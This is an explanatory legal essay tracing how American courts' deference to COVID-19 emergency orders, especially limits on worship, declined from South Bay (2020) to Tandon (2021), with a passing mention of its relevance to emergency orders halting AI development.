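# How courts' deference to COVID-19 emergency orders declined, and what that means for emergency powers to halt AI development

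## Emergency orders and how American courts review them

During the COVID-19 pandemic, American governors and local officials closed businesses, told residents to stay at home and limited how many people could meet in one place. They did so by emergency order, a binding restriction that an executive official issues under a declared emergency. Most people who sued in spring 2020 lost, because judges gave the officials deference, accepting their judgment on facts and policy without demanding full proof. By April 2021 the Supreme Court was blocking limits on religious worship under the hardest test in American constitutional law. Lawyers still disagree about what caused the change. The cause also matters for other emergencies, including one in which a government orders developers to stop training, running or releasing specified AI systems.

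### What governors ordered, and on what authority

The first measures were local. On 10 March 2020 Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York drew a one-mile containment zone around part of New Rochelle, a suburb with an early outbreak. Schools and large facilities in the zone had to close, but grocery stores stayed open and people could come and go. Washington State closed its schools three days later. On 16 March health officials in seven San Francisco Bay Area counties ordered residents to stay at home except for essential work or activities. People called such orders "lockdowns", but Parmet (2020), in *The COVID Cases*, points out that none of them fully confined people. All had exemptions for essential activities, usually including outdoor exercise. Those exemptions later mattered greatly in court, because lawyers for closed churches could compare their clients with whatever was allowed to stay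 open.

Moreland, Herlihy and colleagues (2020), in *Timing of State and Territorial COVID-19 Stay-at-Home Orders*, counted 42 states and territories that issued mandatory stay-at-home orders between March and May 2020, affecting 73 percent of US counties. By the end of May, 22 had softened their orders into advice, 11 had ended them, and one state's supreme court had ruled the state's order invalid. The other eight kept a mandatory order for at least some residents into June. Milder rules, such as caps on gathering size and building occupancy, lasted longer, and the worship cases are mostly about those.

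Governors, rather than boards of health, issued most of the statewide orders, generally under emergency and disaster statutes from the 1960s and 1970s. Under a typical statute, the governor gains additional powers by declaring an emergency. A court can therefore strike down an order either because it violates someone's constitutional rights or because the legislature never authorized it. In the second case, the judge doesn't need to consider whether the order was wise or fair.

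The state statutes rest on the police power, which the reference entry *Police Power* (2006) defines as a state's inherent and general authority to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of its citizens. The federal government has no such general authority and must base each measure on a power that the Constitution lists, such as taxing and spending or regulating interstate commerce. This division was visible in March 2020. On the day of the Bay Area orders, the Trump administration issued only advice, urging older people to stay at home and everyone to avoid groups of more than ten.

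The gap between state and federal power is narrower than it sounds, though. Justia's *Federal Police Power* quotes Justice Louis Brandeis, who upheld the federal wartime ban on alcohol while conceding that the United States lacks the police power. He reasoned that a federal measure resting on a power listed in the Constitution may have the same effects as a state's police regulation. The federal government can therefore order closures if it relies on a listed power, and a federal official acting by order normally needs a statute as well.

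### One gathering limit under two tests

Suppose a governor bars indoor gatherings of more than 50 people, and the owner of a banquet hall with 600 seats sues because she is losing money. Courts do not give such business losses special protection, so the judge applies rational basis review, a lenient test under which a measure stands if it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim. Slowing an epidemic is a legitimate aim, and a smaller crowd gives a respiratory virus fewer people to infect, which more or less settles the case. The owner still loses even if she proves that her hall is huge and well ventilated, or that a limit of 60 would have worked nearly as well, because the governor did not have to pick the best number.

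If the judge applies strict scrutiny to the same limit, the state must show that the limit serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. The state can usually show a compelling interest. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (2020), even Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wanted to block California's cap on church attendance, wrote that the state "undoubtedly" had a compelling interest in fighting the virus.

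States lose because they cannot show that their orders are narrowly tailored. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021) required the government to show that less restrictive measures could not have served its interest, and a round number chosen in a hurry will seldom meet that test. If a governor limits a hall built for 600 to 50 people, the state must explain why it could not have set a percentage of capacity, or required masks and spacing with no cap. If the state also lets 200 masked shoppers into a warehouse store, it must explain why masks would not be enough in the hall.

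The virus, the number and the evidence are the same in both versions, so a great deal rides on which test the judge picks. Lawyers have an old saying that strict scrutiny is "strict in theory, but fatal in fact". The law professor Stephen Vladeck, in *The Most-Favored Right* (2022), gives the reason: rules for the general public rest on generalizations, and so nearly all of them cover too much or too little. (There is a middle tier as well, which courts use for laws that treat men and women differently, among others.)

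### Neutral laws that burden religion

*Employment Division v. Smith* (1990) determines which of the two tests applies to restrictions on worship. Oregon had refused unemployment benefits to a man whose employer fired him for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus prohibited by state law, in a religious ritual. The Supreme Court sided with Oregon. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that if a law applies to everyone and does not single out religion, it is not constitutionally suspect merely because it makes someone's religious practice harder. Otherwise, he argued, believers could demand exemptions from taxes, vaccination, traffic rules and almost any other civic duty. A neutral law that applies to everyone therefore has to pass only rational basis review, while a law that singles out religion has to pass strict scrutiny.

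Under *Smith*, if the 50-person limit covers concerts, lectures and church services alike, a church has no stronger claim than the banquet hall did, and it loses. If the governor allows 50 people in a church and 500 in a cinema, strict scrutiny applies and the state probably loses. Real pandemic orders fell between these two cases. A state would cap worship along with concerts and theatres but exempt supermarkets and offices. Most disputes over worship limits were about whether an order with exemptions like these still counts as a general one, which is not clear from *Smith*.

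*Smith* was unpopular from the start. In 1993 Congress passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which restored strict scrutiny for any law that burdens religious practice. Four years later the Supreme Court held that Congress could not impose this on the states, though the Act still binds the federal government. At least 21 states then passed their own versions, and several state supreme courts found similar protection in their state constitutions. *Smith* remained the baseline in just under half the states, most of them under Democratic control. According to Vladeck, the groups leading the pandemic litigation brought their cases in states without such a statute, so the orders that reached the Supreme Court were far from a random sample. *Smith* outlasted the pandemic cases. In June 2021 three justices wanted to overrule it, but the majority left it in place.

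### Emergency applications

A constitutional case normally takes a long time to reach the Supreme Court. A trial court rules, an appeals court reviews the ruling, and the losing side petitions the justices to take the case. If they agree, full written briefs, oral argument and usually a signed opinion follow. The Court decides about fifty to eighty cases a year this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* (2026). The churches were challenging attendance limits that applied to the coming Sunday's services and could not wait for this process, so they filed emergency applications, which ask an appeals court or the Supreme Court to act at once, before the courts have fully heard the case.

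An application to the Supreme Court goes first to the justice responsible for that part of the country, who may decide it alone or refer it to all nine justices. According to the Court's pamphlet for journalists, *A Reporter's Guide to Applications*, the justices then work from the papers, normally without a hearing, and sometimes confer by phone, and five of them must agree before the full Court grants a stay. The briefs are short, the factual record is often thin, and the order may be one sentence with no reasons. The process can be very fast. In the first *South Bay* case, the Supreme Court refused to block California's cap two weeks after the trial judge had refused.

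The relief an applicant can request depends on who lost in the lower court. If a judge has blocked the 50-person limit, the state asks for a stay, which pauses the judge's ruling during the appeal. If the judge has refused to block the limit, there is nothing to pause, so the church must ask for an injunction pending appeal, an order from the higher court telling the governor to stop enforcing the limit during the appeal.

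A stay is fairly hard to get. The applicant must show a reasonable probability that four justices would agree to hear the case, a fair prospect that a majority would find the lower court wrong, and irreparable harm without the stay. In a close case, the justices may also weigh the harm to each side and to the public.

The standard for an injunction was much stricter. The Court's power to issue one comes from the All Writs Act of 1789, and the justices had long held that they could use it only where the applicant's legal rights were "indisputably clear". Scalia explained in 1986 that a stay restores the situation that existed before a lower court stepped in, whereas an injunction changes a situation the lower courts have chosen to leave alone. Before the first *South Bay* ruling, the Court under Chief Justice John Roberts had issued four such injunctions in almost fifteen years, the last of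 them in 2015. Vladeck concedes that the strict standard may have begun as a limit on single justices acting alone, but he counts seven justices who had written or joined opinions applying it to the full Court.

A refusal under this standard is weak evidence that the limit was lawful, because a justice could think the church had the better argument and still vote against it. Roberts seems to have done this in November 2020, when he voted against blocking New York's limits on worship. New York had already lifted them for the churches that were suing, and he saw no need for an extraordinary remedy.

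The majority in that New York case asked whether the churches were likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm, which is roughly what a trial court asks at the start of a lawsuit. It did not explain why it used this test instead of the "indisputably clear" standard. Vladeck calls the *Tandon* ruling of April 2021 lawless because a right cannot have been indisputably clear beforehand if the ruling itself created it. The *Tandon* majority said its earlier decisions had already made the governing points clear, but this is a weak answer because several of those decisions were orders with no majority opinion. Kavanaugh, who was in that majority, had at least tried to meet the old standard in May 2020, when he wrote that California's cap "indisputably" discriminated against religion. Some of the difference between the 2020 and 2021 results comes from how sure the justices thought they had to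 be before stepping in, rather than from how far they trusted health officials.

No full appeal ever resolved this. Vladeck (2022) observes in *Emergency Relief During Emergencies* that every Supreme Court decision on pandemic health policy up to that point had come on an emergency application, even though the Court had had plenty of time to hear some of the cases in full. The federal government has since filed such applications more often. The Congressional Research Service cites a count of thirty from the second Trump administration between 20 January and 6 November 2025, against nineteen in the four years under President Biden. It also warns that the ruling on an application may be the last one that matters in practice. A lawsuit over an order halting AI development could easily be decided in the same way.

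The table lists the worship rulings up to *Tandon*. "Sent back" means that the Court set aside a lower court's refusal to block a limit and told that court to reconsider, but did not block the limit itself. Most of the dates and votes come from Vladeck's history of the cases. The Nevada figures are from Wolfe (2020), *U.S. Supreme Court turns down church challenge to Nevada pandemic rules*, and the New York figures are from SCOTUSblog's *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn, New York v. Cuomo*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett took Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's seat on 27 October 2020, between the rulings in the second and third rows.

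| Date | Case | Measure | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2020 | *South Bay* v. Newsom (California) | 25% of capacity or 100 people, whichever was lower | 5–4 | Limit stayed in force |
| 24 July 2020 | *Calvary Chapel* v. Sisolak (Nevada) | 50 people | 5–4 | Limit stayed in force |
| 25 November 2020 | *Roman Catholic Diocese* v. Cuomo, with *Agudath Israel* (New York) | 10 or 25 people, depending on the zone | 5–4 | Blocked |
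| 3 December 2020 | *Harvest Rock* v. Newsom (California) | Capacity limits on worship | No public dissent | Sent back |
| 15 December 2020 | *High Plains* v. Polis (Colorado) | Capacity limits on worship | No count published; Kagan dissented | Sent back |
| 15 December 2020 | *Robinson* v. Murphy (New Jersey) | Limits on indoor worship | No count published | Sent back |
| 5 February 2021 | Second *South Bay* and *Harvest Rock* rulings (California) | Ban on indoor worship in the worst-hit areas; 25% cap; singing ban | 6–3 on the indoor ban | Indoor ban blocked; cap and singing ban stayed |
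| 8 February 2021 | *Gish* v. Newsom (California) | Other state limits on worship | No count published | Sent back |
| 26 February 2021 | *Gateway City* v. Newsom (Santa Clara County, California) | County ban on indoor gatherings | 6–3 | Blocked for worship |
| 9 April 2021 | *Tandon* v. Newsom (California) | Three households at gatherings in homes | 5–4 | Blocked for worship |

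## What deference meant in spring 2020

Many of the judges who sided with governors in spring 2020 relied on a 1905 smallpox case, but they read it differently. Some thought it replaced the ordinary constitutional tests with a very lenient one during a health emergency, so that a government could limit almost any right if it had a plausible health reason (the suspension reading). Others thought the usual tests still applied, with the emergency as one of the facts to consider (the ordinary-review reading).

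### A five-dollar fine in Cambridge

Smallpox returned to the United States in 1900, and by 1902 Massachusetts had counted more than 2,300 cases and 284 deaths (Parmet, 2020, *Rediscovering Jacobson in the Era of COVID-19*). A state statute let each town's board of health require vaccination if the board thought it necessary for public health. Anyone over 21 who refused had to pay five dollars. On 27 February 1902, the Cambridge board required vaccination for every resident who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1897. Cambridge only fined people who refused, while officials in neighbouring Boston vaccinated some African Americans, immigrants and labourers by force.

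Henning Jacobson, a Lutheran minister, refused vaccination. He believed that earlier vaccinations had harmed him and one of his sons. At his trial he offered to prove that vaccination often injured people and occasionally killed them, but the judge excluded the evidence as irrelevant and the jury convicted him. His lawyers argued that the law was arbitrary and violated a free man's right to look after his own body. They did not plead religious freedom, probably because the Supreme Court had not yet applied the First Amendment to the states.

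In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court voted 7–2 to uphold a conviction under the state's smallpox vaccination law. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that medical opinion was divided and that the legislature, not a judge or jury, had to decide which method would work best against the disease. A court could strike down a health law only if the law had "no real or substantial relation" to public health or was "beyond all question, a plain, palpable invasion" of constitutional rights. Vaccination had a long record against smallpox, so the Massachusetts law easily survived this test.

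Harlan still expected courts to step in if a town used its power too arbitrarily or went too far beyond what safety required. His example was an adult whose health made vaccination dangerous. Vaccinating such a person would be "cruel and inhuman in the last degree", and Harlan did not believe the legislature had intended that. Jacobson lost partly because he never offered to prove that he was unfit for vaccination in 1902, only that he had suffered from it as a child. Harlan also wrote that officials may quarantine a healthy passenger from an infected ship until an inspection shows that the danger has passed. Quarantine has a natural end point, but Harlan set no general rule about how long emergency measures may last.

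The Court decided *Jacobson* in 1905, decades before it developed rational basis review and strict scrutiny. At the time, it judged nearly every state regulation in much the same way, by asking whether it was reasonable. Parmet explains that nineteenth-century judges did not think of health laws as overriding rights, because they believed nobody had a right to endanger the neighbours. Bexis (2025), on a blog by practising lawyers, points out that *Jacobson* dates from the same term as *Lochner v. New York*, in which the Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours, and that "due process" often meant something very different then.

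Harlan took the "real or substantial relation" test from *Mugler v. Kansas*, an 1887 case about a state ban on alcohol, which didn't involve an emergency either. Later in 1905, the Court cited *Jacobson* when it upheld ordinary rules on the sale of milk. Both facts count against reading *Jacobson* as a special rule for epidemics. The closest modern equivalent of Harlan's test is rational basis review, which a state has to pass even when there is no emergency.

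Later judges extended *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* well beyond its facts. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Final Version of The Irrepressible Myth of Jacobson v. Massachusetts Published*, the law professor Josh Blackman traces how Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes used the case in 1927 to uphold compulsory sterilization, although the most Cambridge had forced anyone to do was pay five dollars.

### Two readings and two orders

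The leading statement of the suspension reading is *In re Abbott* (2020), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas.

On 22 March 2020 Governor Greg Abbott ordered Texas doctors to postpone through 21 April every procedure that was not immediately medically necessary. He wanted to save hospital beds and protective equipment. The order did not mention abortion, but the next day the state's attorney general announced that it covered any abortion not needed to preserve the mother's life or health. Clinics sued. Until 2022 the Supreme Court recognized a constitutional right to abortion, so a state could not ban abortion before the fetus could survive outside the womb or place an "undue burden" on women who sought one. The trial judge treated the order as a ban and blocked the state from applying it to abortions. He declined to guess whether the Supreme Court had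 intended an unstated exception for national emergencies.

On 7 April two of the three appeals judges overturned his decision. They held that in a "society-threatening epidemic" a state may curtail rights as long as its measures pass Harlan's test. Judges, they said, may ask whether a measure is a pretext and whether it lacks exceptions for extreme cases, but may not second-guess whether it is wise or effective. The majority applied this rule to "all constitutional rights" and gave public worship as an example. It conceded that many pandemic measures would be "constitutionally intolerable in ordinary times".

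Even in this ruling, the majority kept some ordinary law. It criticized the trial judge for skipping the undue-burden test, in which a court weighs a restriction's burdens against its benefits. But it then asked whether the burdens exceeded the benefits "beyond question", a much higher standard that few challengers could meet in the first weeks of an epidemic.

The majority also relied on the expiry date of Texas's order. Because the order would lapse within weeks, the judges called it a delay rather than a ban and took the date as a sign that Texas had fitted the measure to the crisis. The clinics replied that many patients would lose the chance to have an abortion altogether, since nobody knew how long the emergency would last and Texas allowed no abortions after 22 weeks. The court answered that the order would end on 21 April even if the emergency continued, and that a patient close to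 the limit could ask for an exception. On 20 April the Fifth Circuit (2020) restated the test in a second ruling, against a narrower version of the trial judge's order.

Judge James Dennis dissented from the first ruling and made a good argument about evidence. Vaccinating a person stops that person from spreading smallpox, but closing an abortion clinic helps only if the clinic uses a significant number of masks and gowns and they then reach the wards that need them. Texas had shown neither. Dennis read *Jacobson* to mean that an emergency makes more restrictions reasonable, but that courts must still check whether they are.

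By the time of the April ruling, judges in Oklahoma, Alabama and Ohio had sided with clinics and blocked similar restrictions, so it is odd that the Texas majority found its own answer "clear and indisputable". Parmet reports that in the Alabama case, the federal appeals court for the Southeast held that *Jacobson* "was not an absolute blank check". The court left doctors free to decide whether an abortion could wait, and it thought the state's restrictions failed even Harlan's test. Another appeals court followed the Texas ruling in a case from Arkansas, so *Jacobson*'s wording did not settle much by itself.

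The two readings would have a judge review a March 2020 stay-at-home order, with the usual exemptions, in different ways. Under the suspension reading, the judge asks whether keeping people apart has a real relation to slowing a respiratory virus. It plainly does, so the order stands. Under the ordinary-review reading, the test depends on who is suing. A shopkeeper who has lost her customers gets rational basis review and loses. Someone who wants to hold a protest march has a stronger claim, and the state has to show that the order serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The state could probably show that too in March 2020, when there was no vaccine or treatment. Both readings lead to the same result, but the second requires the state to justify the order, and that justification may fail once the facts change.

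The two readings lead to different results for an abortion ban. Under the suspension reading, the ban survives because surgical abortions use protective equipment and a hospital may run short. Under the ordinary-review reading, a judge has to weigh the equipment saved against the harm to patients. Of the 53,843 abortions in Texas in 2017, 36,793 were surgical. Most of the rest presumably involved pills, and the clinics argued that handing over pills uses no protective equipment. Texas answered that the required examinations and follow-up visits do. A patient who passes the legal limit while she waits can no longer get a legal abortion in the state. On that record, the state would probably lose under ordinary review, at least for abortions by pill and for patients near the limit.

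The choice between the readings therefore matters most when the ordinary test is demanding and the measure does little for public health. It hardly changed the outcome for most business closures and stay-at-home orders. The right at stake may also have mattered. *Shifting Standards of Judicial Review During the Coronavirus Pandemic* (Mariner, 2021) argues that some judges changed the standards in ways that could permanently weaken the right to abortion and strengthen the right to worship.

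### Roberts's concurrence in *South Bay*

In its first ruling on a pandemic limit on worship, on 29 May 2020, the Supreme Court left California's attendance cap in force. A church had applied that Tuesday, hoping to hold services on Pentecost Sunday. According to the reporter Amy Howe, Chief Justice Roberts cast the deciding vote and explained it in a late-night opinion. No other justice joined the opinion, which was about two pages long, and the four who voted with him gave no reasons. His reasoning alone became known as the *South Bay* standard.

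Roberts began by noting that COVID-19 had no known cure, effective treatment or vaccine, and that people without symptoms could spread it. He described California's limits as temporary. He then turned to the "indisputably clear" standard for an emergency injunction. That standard depends on the stage of the lawsuit, not the age of the emergency, so it would apply equally to a church that filed such an application in week two or in month ten. If the case went on to a full hearing, the standard would no longer apply, even if the virus were spreading faster than ever.

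Roberts then briefly applied ordinary First Amendment reasoning. He thought the cap appeared consistent with religious freedom because lectures, concerts and theatres faced similar or stricter limits, while grocery stores and banks were different kinds of places. The main dispute in the later cases was whether he had compared worship with the right activities. But he would not have needed to make any comparison if he had suspended the ordinary tests.

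Roberts wrote in his concurrence that when to lift restrictions on particular activities is a "dynamic and fact-intensive matter subject to reasonable disagreement". This left officials to decide how long each restriction should last. A governor could plausibly have quoted that sentence ten months in, even though people sometimes cite the concurrence as an example of deference that suited only the early weeks.

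Roberts's first reason was political accountability. He wrote that the Constitution mainly entrusts the people's safety and health to "the politically accountable officials of the States", quoting *Jacobson* for part of the sentence. This reason does not weaken with time, because a governor is as answerable to voters at the end of an emergency as at the start. But Harlan's sentence in *Jacobson* was about the division of work between the states and Washington, not between elected officials and judges. He wrote that health was "in the first instance" for Massachusetts to protect, and that such matters do not ordinarily concern the national government. A federal agency that cited the sentence to defend a nationwide order would have to address the remark about the national government, which Roberts left out.

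He added that federal judges lack the "background, competence, and expertise" to assess public health. That lack is also mostly permanent, because a judge can learn a good deal from a year of expert testimony without gaining an epidemiologist's expertise.

Scientific uncertainty is the ground for deference that depends most on time. Roberts quoted *Marshall v. United States* (1974), which gives officials especially broad latitude in areas "fraught with medical and scientific uncertainties". In May 2020 nobody could say with much confidence how far the virus travelled in a large room or how well masks worked. As officials learned more, a rule they could defend as a guess in May would need better support by winter. But the latitude depends on how much is known rather than on the date. A new variant could bring the uncertainty back. *Marshall* itself was about the treatment of drug addiction,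 where the uncertainty had lasted for decades and there was no emergency.

The last ground was that local officials were "actively shaping their response to changing facts on the ground". This was certainly true of California. National Review noted that the case had changed a good deal in the week before the ruling, because the orders had barred churches from meeting in person when the appeals court considered them. The argument is weaker when conditions change slowly. Officials also make some of the changes themselves, so if courts defer because the rules keep changing, a state can gain deference by changing them whenever a court reviews them. On the day of the California ruling, the Supreme Court turned down an application from two Illinois churches in a short order that cited new state guidance. The churches' lawyers complained that Illinois had dropped its ten-person limit only hours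 before its brief was due, having said three weeks earlier that numerical limits would last 12 to 18 months.

Of these grounds, uncertainty and changing facts usually weaken as an emergency goes on, though not on a fixed schedule. Accountability and expertise do not weaken much. The high bar for an injunction depends on the stage of the lawsuit.

Neither written opinion at the Supreme Court in the case adopted the suspension reading. Roberts did not quote Harlan's "real or substantial relation" test or cite *Abbott*. Justice Kavanaugh's dissent did not mention *Jacobson*, though he too accepted that a state has "substantial room to draw lines, especially in an emergency".

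### What lower courts made of it

Blackman, in *The "Essential" Free Exercise Clause*, finds that more than a hundred judges relied on Roberts's concurrence between June and November 2020, though another passage gives that figure for cases. He calls the concurrence a "superprecedent". Worship cases made up the largest group, and in all but one of those he lists, the court relied on the concurrence and ruled against the house of worship. Judges also cited it in disputes over postal voting, prison conditions, gun shops, quarantine, mask rules and evictions, and in suits by a billiard hall and the organizers of a chuck wagon race.

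The number of citations shows how popular the opinion was, but not how many cases it decided. Some of the judges on Blackman's list cited it and still ruled against the government. A Connecticut judge granted an injunction in a gun case, and judges in several prison cases granted early release. Blackman observes that some churches had won before *South Bay* and that churches consistently lost afterwards, which suggests the opinion had an effect. But the states were also loosening their limits over the same months, so the later churches were often challenging milder rules. Counts of rulings, such as Kenny Mok and Eric Posner's, measure the change better than counts of citations.

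Blackman thinks the lower courts read far too much into the opinion, and on the whole he is right. It was a solo opinion on an emergency application, and it did not concern guns or ballots. Roberts also applied a much stricter standard than a trial judge applies to a preliminary injunction. A trial judge who adopted his conclusion without noticing this difference gave the state the benefit of a standard that did not apply in her court.

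He goes too far, though, when he writes that Roberts relied "entirely on equitable considerations", meaning the rules about when a court should step in rather than the merits of the claim. Roberts also said that the cap appeared consistent with the First Amendment. That was a tentative view on the merits, and a trial judge considering a similar cap could reasonably give it some weight. For example, when the Illinois churches' case returned in June to the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois, the state won under ordinary review. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the court sided with Roberts, but he started from *Employment Division v. Smith* and compared worship with other activities himself, admitting that some warehouse workers might face much the same risk as worshippers.

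Other courts conflated the concurrence with *Abbott* and treated Roberts's single quotation from *Jacobson* as approval of the suspension reading, which the concurrence's text doesn't support. Justice Gorsuch nevertheless blamed Roberts for that reading in November 2020, and Roberts denied having meant it.

### Whether to suspend ordinary review

Vladeck and Lindsay Wiley, a specialist in public health law, argued against the suspension reading on 9 April 2020, two days after *Abbott*, and soon expanded their argument into an essay. Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, endorsed the argument on The Volokh Conspiracy, the blog where Blackman also writes, and later reviewed the essay for Jotwell, a site where academics recommend each other's work. Wiley and Vladeck made three objections.

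They argued first that suspending rights makes sense only if the crisis will be short and have a recognizable end. People can accept a three-day curfew after a hurricane because they know when it will be over. Nobody could say when the pandemic would end, so a court that suspended the usual tests in April 2020 was suspending them indefinitely. Farber (2020) notes that courts stressed that the restrictions they upheld were short-term, which suggests that judges took this concern seriously even as they deferred.

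They also thought suspending ordinary review was unnecessary. Most modern constitutional tests already involve weighing the public need for a restriction against its burden, and in an epidemic the need is enormous. They predicted that most of the restrictions would have survived ordinary review, with the abortion bans as the likely exception. The Illinois ruling fits this prediction.

Their most serious objection was that courts may be the only institution able to push back when officials overreach. A government can use a real emergency as a pretext, and a judge who is not allowed to look at the evidence will not find out. They cited *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court accepted the army's claims of military necessity and upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The Fifth Circuit did allow judges to check for pretext, but it is hard to see how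 a judge can detect one without asking whether the measure works, since the best clue is often that a measure does almost nothing for its stated purpose.

People who want more deference make a serious argument that courts can't correct their mistakes fast enough in an epidemic. Confirmed cases in the United States rose from 15,219 on 19 March 2020 to 330,891 on 6 April, according to the figures in *Abbott*. If a trial judge wrongly blocks a health measure for two weeks while cases are rising that fast, no appeal can undo the infections. Evidence of whether the measure works doesn't exist yet, so a test that requires it will tend to favour the side that doesn't have to produce it. Someone still has to decide, as Harlan said, and a board of health is a better choice than whichever judge draws the case. Farber compares outbreaks to threats to national security, which also call for decisive government,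 though he finds that courts in 2020 gave governors wide leeway without giving up their own role.

The comparison with war has a troubling history. In 1865 John Bingham argued that a military commission could try the people accused of plotting Lincoln's assassination. *Judicial Review in Times of Emergency* recounts his claim that in wartime the rights of peacetime "must yield to the wants, interests, and necessities of the nation". The commission convicted all eight defendants and sentenced four of them to death. Mistaken deference can also cause irreversible harm. If a patient passes the legal limit for an abortion while a court defers, she can't get her choice back on appeal.

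The argument from speed justifies accepting officials' predictions about the virus when nobody has better ones, but it doesn't justify skipping the legal question. A judge can accept the health department's judgment that large indoor gatherings spread disease and still decide for herself whether a state has a good reason to close one kind of gathering and leave another open. Ordinary review lets judges do both, so Wiley and Vladeck have the stronger argument for most orders and most rights.

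The claim that the ordinary tests can adapt to an emergency is weakest for strict scrutiny. Courts can easily adapt rational basis review, or a test that weighs burdens against benefits. But strict scrutiny requires a state to rule out less restrictive alternatives, which it can hardly do with three weeks of data, however new the emergency is.

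## The equal-treatment test that replaced deference for worship

Because a state can seldom pass strict scrutiny, most of the worship cases depended on whether an order with exemptions still counted as neutral and generally applicable under *Employment Division v. Smith*. By the end of 2020 all nine justices accepted that a state may not treat worship worse than a comparable secular activity, meaning one that poses a similar risk. They disagreed about which activities were comparable, and in most of the cases that disagreement decided the outcome. Several justices also wrote about how long the emergency had lasted, but the Court did not rely on this in its only two majority opinions of any length on worship limits, in the New York case of November 2020 and in *Tandon v. Newsom* in April 2021.

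### Casinos and churches in Nevada

On 28 May 2020 Governor Steve Sisolak of Nevada limited indoor worship to 50 people, whatever the size of the building. He let casinos, restaurants, bars, gyms and bowling alleys fill to half their capacity, which meant thousands of people in a large Las Vegas casino. Calvary Chapel, a rural church, wanted to hold 45-minute services for about 90 people, half its own capacity, with six feet between families. Nevada pointed out that museums, zoos and trade schools also faced stricter limits than casinos, and that state officials supervised casinos closely. On 24 July, in *Calvary Chapel Dayton Valley v. Sisolak*, five Supreme Court justices rejected the church's request in a single sentence. They gave no reasons, so nobody knows which activities they would have compared with worship.

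The four dissenters compared the church with the casinos. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that gamblers crowd around tables and take off their masks to drink, and that the average visitor to Las Vegas goes to more than six casinos. Spectators at a bowling tournament could sit together in groups of 50, while Calvary Chapel could admit no more than 50 people in total, even with its room half empty. In the first *South Bay* case, Chief Justice Roberts had distinguished places where crowds stay for a long time from places that people pass through. That distinction did not justify Nevada's rule, because people stay in casinos for hours.

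The dissenters were right on the facts, and the high bar for an emergency injunction probably best explains the result. Vladeck writes that none of the dissenters argued that the church had cleared that bar, but Alito did argue this, though only in one sentence.

Justice Kavanaugh's dissent is the fullest judicial defence of the "most-favored" theory of religious exercise. The name comes from trade treaties in which a country promises a partner the best terms it gives anyone, and the law professor Douglas Laycock applied it to religion in 1990. Vladeck considers a 1999 ruling by Alito, then an appeals judge, an important early precedent. The police department in Newark, New Jersey, let officers grow beards for medical reasons but not for religious ones, and two Sunni Muslim officers sued and won. Alito reasoned that a department willing to make a medical exception but not a religious one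 was probably discriminating.

In Kavanaugh's version, a judge first asks whether a law creates a favoured class of organizations and leaves religious ones out of it. If so, the state must justify leaving them out, even if the law leaves out some secular organizations too. The judge doesn't have to decide whether a church is more like a factory or a museum. Kavanaugh also rejected Nevada's economic argument. He found it understandable that the state wanted to save jobs in casinos and restaurants, but he thought a state could not rank worship below gambling just because worship makes no profit.

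### New York's red and orange zones

New York's limits were much tighter. Governor Cuomo sorted neighbourhoods into coloured zones by infection rate. In a red zone, a house of worship could admit 10 people or a quarter of its capacity, whichever was lower. In the orange zone around it, the limit was 25 people or a third of capacity, and in a yellow zone it was half of capacity. The Catholic diocese in Brooklyn and Agudath Israel, an Orthodox Jewish organization, challenged the fixed caps of 10 and 25. By then Justice Barrett had replaced Justice Ginsburg on the Supreme Court, and on 25 November five justices blocked the caps in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020).

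The majority compared houses of worship with the businesses that New York had left alone. In a red zone, any business the state called essential could admit as many people as it liked, including acupuncturists, campgrounds, garages and every plant that made chemicals or microelectronics. In an orange zone, even non-essential businesses could set their own limits. A state health official had testified that hundreds of people might shop at one large Brooklyn store on a given day.

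Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, compared worship with concerts, films and lectures, which also gather a crowd indoors for an hour or more. New York had closed cinemas, concert venues and sports arenas in these zones completely, so by her comparison it was treating worship better than similar secular activities. The trial judge in the diocese's case had reached the same view after hearing witnesses. When Justice Gorsuch offered liquor stores and bicycle repair shops as counterexamples, Sotomayor answered that their customers don't generally stay for an hour to sing and talk together. She also cited a brief in which the American Medical Association said that religious services have all the known risk factors.

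The majority's choice of comparison made the caps very hard to defend. The order immediately affected 26 of the diocese's churches. Nearly all seat at least 500 people and two seat more than 1,000, so a cap of 10 could leave the largest churches less than 1% full. The majority noted that New York could have tied attendance to the size of the building. Even Roberts, who dissented, said the caps seemed "unduly restrictive".

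The majority also relied on the applicants' record of holding services at a quarter or a third of capacity for months without an outbreak. Parmet (2022), in *From the Shadows*, objects that on this reasoning a state could not restrict a particular church until it had spread the disease. This somewhat overstates the opinion, because the safety record was only one of several reasons, but the worry is fair for any test that counts the absence of past infections against a measure meant to prevent future ones.

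Parmet also points to a narrower ground for the ruling: Cuomo's public remarks, which could suggest he was targeting Orthodox Jews. If the majority had relied on them, it would have warned governors not to single out a religious minority. The majority mentioned the remarks but set them aside, saying the exemptions were enough to show unequal treatment. Every state's orders had exemptions, so the ruling reached far beyond New York.

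By the time the Court ruled, on the night before Thanksgiving, the caps no longer bound anyone who had sued. New York had moved the plaintiffs' neighbourhoods into yellow zones, where they could fill half their seats, more than they had asked for. Roberts dissented for this reason, and it is central to Vladeck's criticism of the ruling. Vladeck points out that federal courts normally act against a future injury only if it is "certainly impending", and he calls the threat to the plaintiffs hypothetical.

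The majority replied that the threat was constant. It listed eight dates in about five weeks on which Cuomo had changed the zones, and said he gave no notice. Justice Stephen Breyer suggested that if the caps returned, the applicants could return to the Court by letter and get a ruling within hours. The majority doubted this, because the diocese had already waited thirteen days and another weekend of services might pass before the Court ruled.

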